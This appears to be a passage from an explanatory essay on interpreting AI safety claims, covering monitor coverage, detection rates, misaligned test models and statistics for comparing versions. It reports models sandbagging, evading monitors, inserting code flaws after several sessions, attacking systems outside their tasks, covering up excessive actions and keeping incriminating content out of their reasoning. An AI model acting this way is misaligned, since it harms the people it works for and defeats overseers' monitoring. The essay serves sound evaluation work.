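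The word "monitored" can also describe very different levels of coverage. According to a blog commentary on the company's own report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one monitor covered 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. If a monitor samples each step of a 100-step run independently at 0.2%, it has an 18% chance of seeing at least one step. The commentary adds that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

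The percentage therefore fairly describes what the monitors flagged, but "rare" is a poor description of how often runs go wrong. Giving the numbers of flagged and monitored runs would be more useful.

Anthropic also writes that the monitoring "did not surface any instance of evaluation sandbagging, overtly malicious actions" or long-term strategic deception. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. "Did not surface" is more careful than "there were none", but how much it shows depends on what the monitors can detect. Anthropic published some of their detection rates in April 2026. One monitor flagged 96% of conversations from a test of secret side tasks and 72% of artificial examples of misaligned reasoning. Another missed nearly all attacks that used the best strategy found by a tester from METR.

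That tester had advantages a model wouldn't have. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that monitors would have caught the tester almost immediately if they had also covered the tester's notes and brainstorming. So the lack of monitor alerts is decent evidence against clumsy or openly malicious behaviour, but weaker evidence against skilful evasion, especially since Anthropic found that the new model was among its best models at completing covert tasks undetected.

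The April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview contains a similar sentence. Anthropic "did not observe evidence of propensities that could significantly increase risk", except that the model sometimes took excessive measures to finish difficult tasks and in rare cases seemed to cover them up. Anthropic's methods included simulated temptations, an automated audit and monitoring of early use inside the company.

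Anthropic had also tested its audits on models it had deliberately misaligned. The audits caught such models in earlier exercises but missed the latest one, which put flaws into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's monitoring did detect this behaviour. By publishing the miss, Anthropic gave readers a way to judge the audit. The phrase "did not observe evidence" fits the audit's design if the miss is reported with it, but quoting the phrase alone makes the result sound stronger than it is.

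After reviewing AI agents inside four companies, METR wrote that it knew of no agents "taking egregious actions to gain long-term power", except in artificial scenarios. METR had collected incidents from public reports, private reports by the companies and its own tests. Such a collection can include only incidents that somebody noticed, and it doesn't show how many runs they came from. METR's wording is suitably modest because it states only what METR knew and doesn't imply a rate.

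OpenAI's conclusion from one test of GPT-6 Astra fits the test's design even better. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark and planted a second, forbidden route to the answer in the surrounding infrastructure. The older GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden route in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI writes that "a zero observed attack rate here does not establish" that Astra would respect every limit on its authority in real settings. It explains that the test covered two planted services in unusually difficult challenges and provides little evidence about other tasks.

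The result for Sol works as a positive control because it shows that the test can expose a model that attacks often. The caution against reading Astra's zero as "Astra does not attack systems outside its task" was also justified, at least for simulations. The UK AI Security Institute ran different simulated challenges for the same system card, and Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access. It still did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra sometimes recognised that the environment was simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that influenced its behaviour.

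### Comparing a new version with the old one

Re-testing only the failures already found exaggerates improvement. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time in each of 100 scenarios. Testers run each scenario once and see about ten failures. The company then makes a change that has no effect, and the testers re-run the ten scenarios that failed. They will see about one failure, which looks like a 90% drop, but the old version would also have failed about once if they had re-run it on those ten scenarios.

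Re-running the old version on the same ten scenarios would reveal this, but not whether the new version had only learned to handle those ten. To find that out, testers need to search each version afresh with the same hours, tools and number of attempts. A team that has already searched the old version will be better at it the second time, which makes the new version look worse. It is better to use several teams, start half on each version, and not tell them which one they have.

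The number of campaigns also matters. If ten independent campaigns against each version break the old one eight times and the new one twice, two equally weak versions would show a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time. The expense test is far less conclusive, because an unchanged agent with a 1 in 12 chance of failing each run would complete a second set of 12 without a failure 35% of the time.

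OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had written to break earlier models. OpenAI says that the earlier models' lower scores are therefore to be expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. This helps to show that Astra hadn't just learned one attacker's patterns, but the set still favors Astra over its predecessors. OpenAI's tests with attackers that adapt to each model's answers are a fairer comparison, and Astra did better than earlier models on those too.

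The 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI's staff avoid this kind of selection, because nobody chose them for having defeated the older model. On the same tasks, the monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are independent, the reduction is between 30% and 69%. "Fewer flags for serious misbehaviour on these tasks" is therefore a sound claim. "Safer" is a broader claim, and flags for searching for credentials became more common.

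Fewer flags could also mean that the monitor missed more misbehaviour. It relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than that of earlier models. If the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour at half the rate it caught Sol's, Astra's 34 flags would be equivalent to 68 for Sol, and most of the improvement would disappear. Testers who compare versions should measure the detection rate for each one.

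Comparing two versions usually takes more runs than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 independent prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, whereas 299 runs without a failure are enough to put an upper bound of 1% on one version's rate.

### Turning a bound into a decision

A manager may find such careful wording useless, because "We don't know how often this would happen in use" doesn't settle whether to switch on the expense agent. Governments have a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

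The manager can turn a bound into a decision by stating what an error costs. Suppose letting the agent pay claims without human approval saves €4 per claim, and a wrong payment costs €800 on average. The agent then saves money if it fails on fewer than 0.5% of claims (4/800). The company can decide before the test that it will drop human approval if the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.5% or lower. That takes 598 runs without a failure on randomly drawn claims. The 12 hand-picked runs give no such bound, so the company keeps human approval.

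The manager can also limit the cost of an error by requiring approval for claims above €100. A wrong payment made without approval then costs at most €100, and the acceptable failure rate rises to 4%. The company then needs 74 clean runs on randomly drawn claims of up to €100. If the testers found a failure with a forged receipt, the company can act on it without knowing the failure rate, for example by requiring approval whenever the account on a receipt differs from the one in the staff records.

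Kaur's rule sets the required shift in the odds from the relative cost of the two mistakes. The cost of a serious AI failure may be impossible to state precisely, but the rule is not very sensitive to it. With the earlier cost ratio of 100 and even odds before the test, a regulator needs 915 clean prompts if an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and an acceptable one fails half as often. A regulator who puts the ratio at ten needs 458, so a tenfold disagreement about cost only doubles the number of prompts. The failure rate matters much more. At a ratio of 100, and with the acceptable model still failing half as often, the number rises to 9,204 if the unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and to 92,097 if it fails 0.01% of the time.
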